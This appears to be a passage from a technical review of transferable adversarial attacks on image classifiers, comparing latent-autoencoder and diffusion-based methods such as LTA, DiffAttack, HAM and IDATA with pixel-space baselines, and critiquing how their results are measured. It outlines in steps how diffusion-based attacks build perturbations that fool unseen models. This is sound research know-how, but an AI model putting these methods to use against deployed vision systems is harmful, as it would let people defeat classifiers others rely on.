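| Version, with ResNet-50 as surrogate | Average success | PSNR | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 25.98 dB | 12.8 levels |
| Latent steps only | 96.8% | 19.87 dB | 25.9 levels |
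| Latent steps and blurring | 82.0% | 22.98 dB | 18.1 levels |
| Latent steps, blurring and random transformations | 90.3% | 22.06 dB | 20.1 levels |
| Full LTA, including the soft penalty | 89.9% | 22.26 dB | 19.7 levels |
| P2FA, for comparison | 83.4% | 26.92 dB | 11.5 levels |

Without blurring, the latent steps succeeded more often but changed the pictures much more. With blurring and no random transformations, LTA's success rate fell slightly below P2FA's, even though its perturbations were still over 50% larger. Adding the random transformations raised LTA's success rate by 8.3 percentage points. Pixel-space attacks can use these transformations too, since they don't need a decoder. Shaar and colleagues ran the baselines with their recommended settings, so the comparison doesn't show how P2FA or BFA would do with the same transformations.

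Full decoding makes it hard for LTA to match P2FA's perturbation size, because encoding and decoding alone changes an image more than P2FA's attack does.

The same problem is worse with the VGG-16 surrogate. LTA had its largest lead in the study there, with an average success rate of 98.4% compared with 79.3% for ILPD, the best baseline for that surrogate. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 learns simple features that many classifiers share. But LTA's perturbations were also largest with this surrogate, with a typical change of 29.4 levels compared with 14.5 for ILPD.

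Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation either. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, DiffAttack changed pictures by a typical 17.4 levels, not far below LTA, yet fooled the transformers only 41.9% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that decoded perturbations of about 20 levels can transfer very well from a CNN to transformers, but not the claim that LTA beats pixel-space attacks within a budget of 16/255. On unseen CNNs, LTA trailed P2FA even though LTA's perturbations were larger.

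### An experiment that would isolate the decoder

The easiest check is to raise P2FA's perturbation limit until its typical change also reaches 19.7 levels. If the original limit was 16/255 and the perturbations grow in proportion, the new limit would be about 27/255. If P2FA then matched LTA on the transformers, the size of the perturbations would be enough to explain LTA's lead.

A smaller budget would make a better test, because large changes can cause errors just by degrading the picture. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that transfer studies have been moving from 16/255 to 8/255 and even 4/255, since strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends untargeted attacks at 4/255, using only pictures that every model in the comparison already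 classifies correctly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers on transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They report that there is still no common standard and warn that this can bias comparisons.

To separate the decoder from smoothness and size, a tester could compare three perturbations:

1. an ordinary pixel-space perturbation
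2. a pixel-space perturbation smoothed to have the same frequency spectrum as the decoded one
3. a decoded perturbation, added to the original picture by residual superposition

The ordinary, smoothed and decoded perturbations should have the same L∞ limit and L2 length, and the attacks should use the same loss, optimiser, number of steps and random transformations. If the smoothed perturbation fools unqueried models more often than the ordinary one, smoothness helps. If the decoded perturbation fools them more often still, the decoder adds something beyond smoothness, perhaps because its changes follow the shapes of objects.

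Superposition is essential here because the reconstruction error from full decoding would alone exceed a budget of 4/255 or 8/255. The tester should report CNNs and transformers separately and repeat the experiment with a transformer as the surrogate, because an overall average can hide opposite results on the two kinds of target.

### Diffusion-based attacks

LTA uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Other attacks also use the diffusion model, which starts from a noisy code and removes the noise in steps. A typical attack works as follows:

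1. Encode the picture to get its code.
2. Run the denoising process in reverse to turn the code into a noisier one.
3. Add a perturbation to the noisy code.
4. Remove the noise step by step and decode the result.
5. Backpropagate the surrogate's loss through the decoder and all the denoising steps, then update the perturbation.

Each denoising step multiplies the latent gradient by another transposed Jacobian. With two steps, whose Jacobians are K₁ and K₂, the gradient for the noisy code is K₂ᵀK₁ᵀJᵀg, where K₁ belongs to the last step before decoding. The diffusion model can therefore change the direction of the attack more than the decoder alone does.

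The first widely used attack of this kind was DiffAttack. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) claims that it is hard to notice and highly transferable. In the small study by Shaar and colleagues, DiffAttack was hard to notice compared with the other attacks, but its transfer rates were among the lowest. Some related methods combine diffusion with pixel-space attacks. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes one, Diff-PGD, which passes the image through a diffusion model while computing the gradient, to keep the result looking natural.

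DiffAttack perturbs the code at a single noise level. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (AAAI 2026) that the errors from this perturbation build up during the remaining steps. Their hierarchical attack, HAM, perturbs the code again at every step. It removes the part of the gradient that points along the model's predicted noise, then resets the mean and variance of each channel of the code to those of the unattacked picture. It also replaces text prompts with guidance from the code itself.

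The table shows average success on nine unseen models. ACA is another diffusion-based attack, and DIM is a pixel-space attack from 2019.

| Surrogate | HAM | ACA | DiffAttack | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6% | 63.9% | 60.4% | 45.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 67.6% | 61.6% | 59.4% | 40.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 56.1% | 62.3% | 34.5% | 42.1% |
| Swin-B (a transformer) | 63.4% | 63.2% | 59.7% | 43.4% |

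The 10–20% improvement in transferability claimed in the abstract is a relative increase over DiffAttack. With ResNet-50, for instance, an increase from 60.4% to 66.6% is 10% in relative terms but 6.2 percentage points. HAM beats ACA by 0.2 to 6.0 points on three surrogates but loses by 6.2 points on Inception-v3. However, HAM changes the pictures far less: with ResNet-50, its LPIPS was 0.197, compared with 0.725 for ACA. It also took 21.6 seconds per picture, while ACA took more than 200.

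These success rates include ordinary classification errors. The same nine target models used with ResNet-50 mislabelled 11.9% of the pictures before any attack, so the 66.6% rate overstates HAM's effect.

As with LTA, HAM's advantage over pixel-space attacks depends on the target model. In transfers from ResNet-50, HAM and DIM did about equally well on the three unseen CNNs, averaging 75.8% and 76.7%. On the four transformers, HAM averaged 60.2% and DIM 24.5%. But DIM is an old baseline, and newer pixel-space attacks such as P2FA and BFA might narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues also don't report the size of the changes in any pixel norm.

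Success rates from different papers are a poor basis for ranking these attacks. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, DiffAttack fooled ViT-B/16 on 49.7% of images in Wang and colleagues' test but only 29.4% in Shaar and colleagues' test. On MobileNet-v2, the figures were 76.6% and 51.5%. These gaps between two tests of the same attack are larger than most of the differences between attacks.

Backpropagating through many denoising steps also takes a lot of memory, because the attacker normally stores the intermediate results of every step. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a pair of linked codes that make each step exactly reversible. The attack can then recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. IDATA also confines the perturbation to the low-frequency part of the noisy code. Pan and colleagues report better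 transfer than earlier diffusion-based attacks, but like those attacks, IDATA sets no strict limit on the change in pixels. Its results therefore don't show whether low-frequency latent changes transfer better when the pixel change is the same size.

### Attacks on a model's own representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's internal representations usually fail to transfer. This seems at first to conflict with LTA's success.

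The argument starts with two networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently. Suppose the first network represents a picture as two numbers, (a, b), and outputs a. The second represents it as (b, a) and also outputs a. Adding (1, 0) to the first network's representation raises its output by 1, but adding it to the second's changes only b and leaves the output the same. Changing the picture itself has the same effect on both outputs.

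Gupta and colleagues extend this to a random rotation of a representation with H numbers. The best attack on the first network is then as likely to lower the second network's loss as to raise it, and its average effect is zero. The effect in either direction is typically 1/√H the size of its effect on the first network, or about 4% when H is 512. The researchers acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

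One experiment used ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. The attack sought a single perturbation that would make one classifier give 20 images of the same class a particular wrong label. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other classifiers. Perturbations of the internal layers succeeded on the attacked classifier but rarely on the others, apart from occasional successes at the first layer.

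The L∞ limits ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit let an attack change a pixel by about 64 of 256 levels, so the experiment compares two kinds of attack but doesn't show how well small pixel perturbations transfer.

Attacks on representations transferred when the models stored information in nearly the same way. In tests on language models, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one model on three different data sets. The resulting models had representations with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and attacks on one often worked on the others. Between independently developed models, the similarity was below 0.05 and attacks mostly failed to transfer.

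LTA and the diffusion-based attacks don't need this kind of alignment. They change a latent code in the attacker's autoencoder, decode it and send the target an ordinary image. The target never receives the latent step v, so its internal representation doesn't have to resemble the autoencoder's. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, these are attacks on the data. Two classifiers that compute the same function would give the same output for D(z + v), even if they represent it differently.

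Decoded pictures may therefore still transfer, but the finding gives no reason to expect them to transfer better than pictures altered directly in pixel space. The finding would apply to an attacker who added v to the internal code of a target that has its own encoder, because a step computed in one autoencoder's latent space could have a quite different effect in another's.
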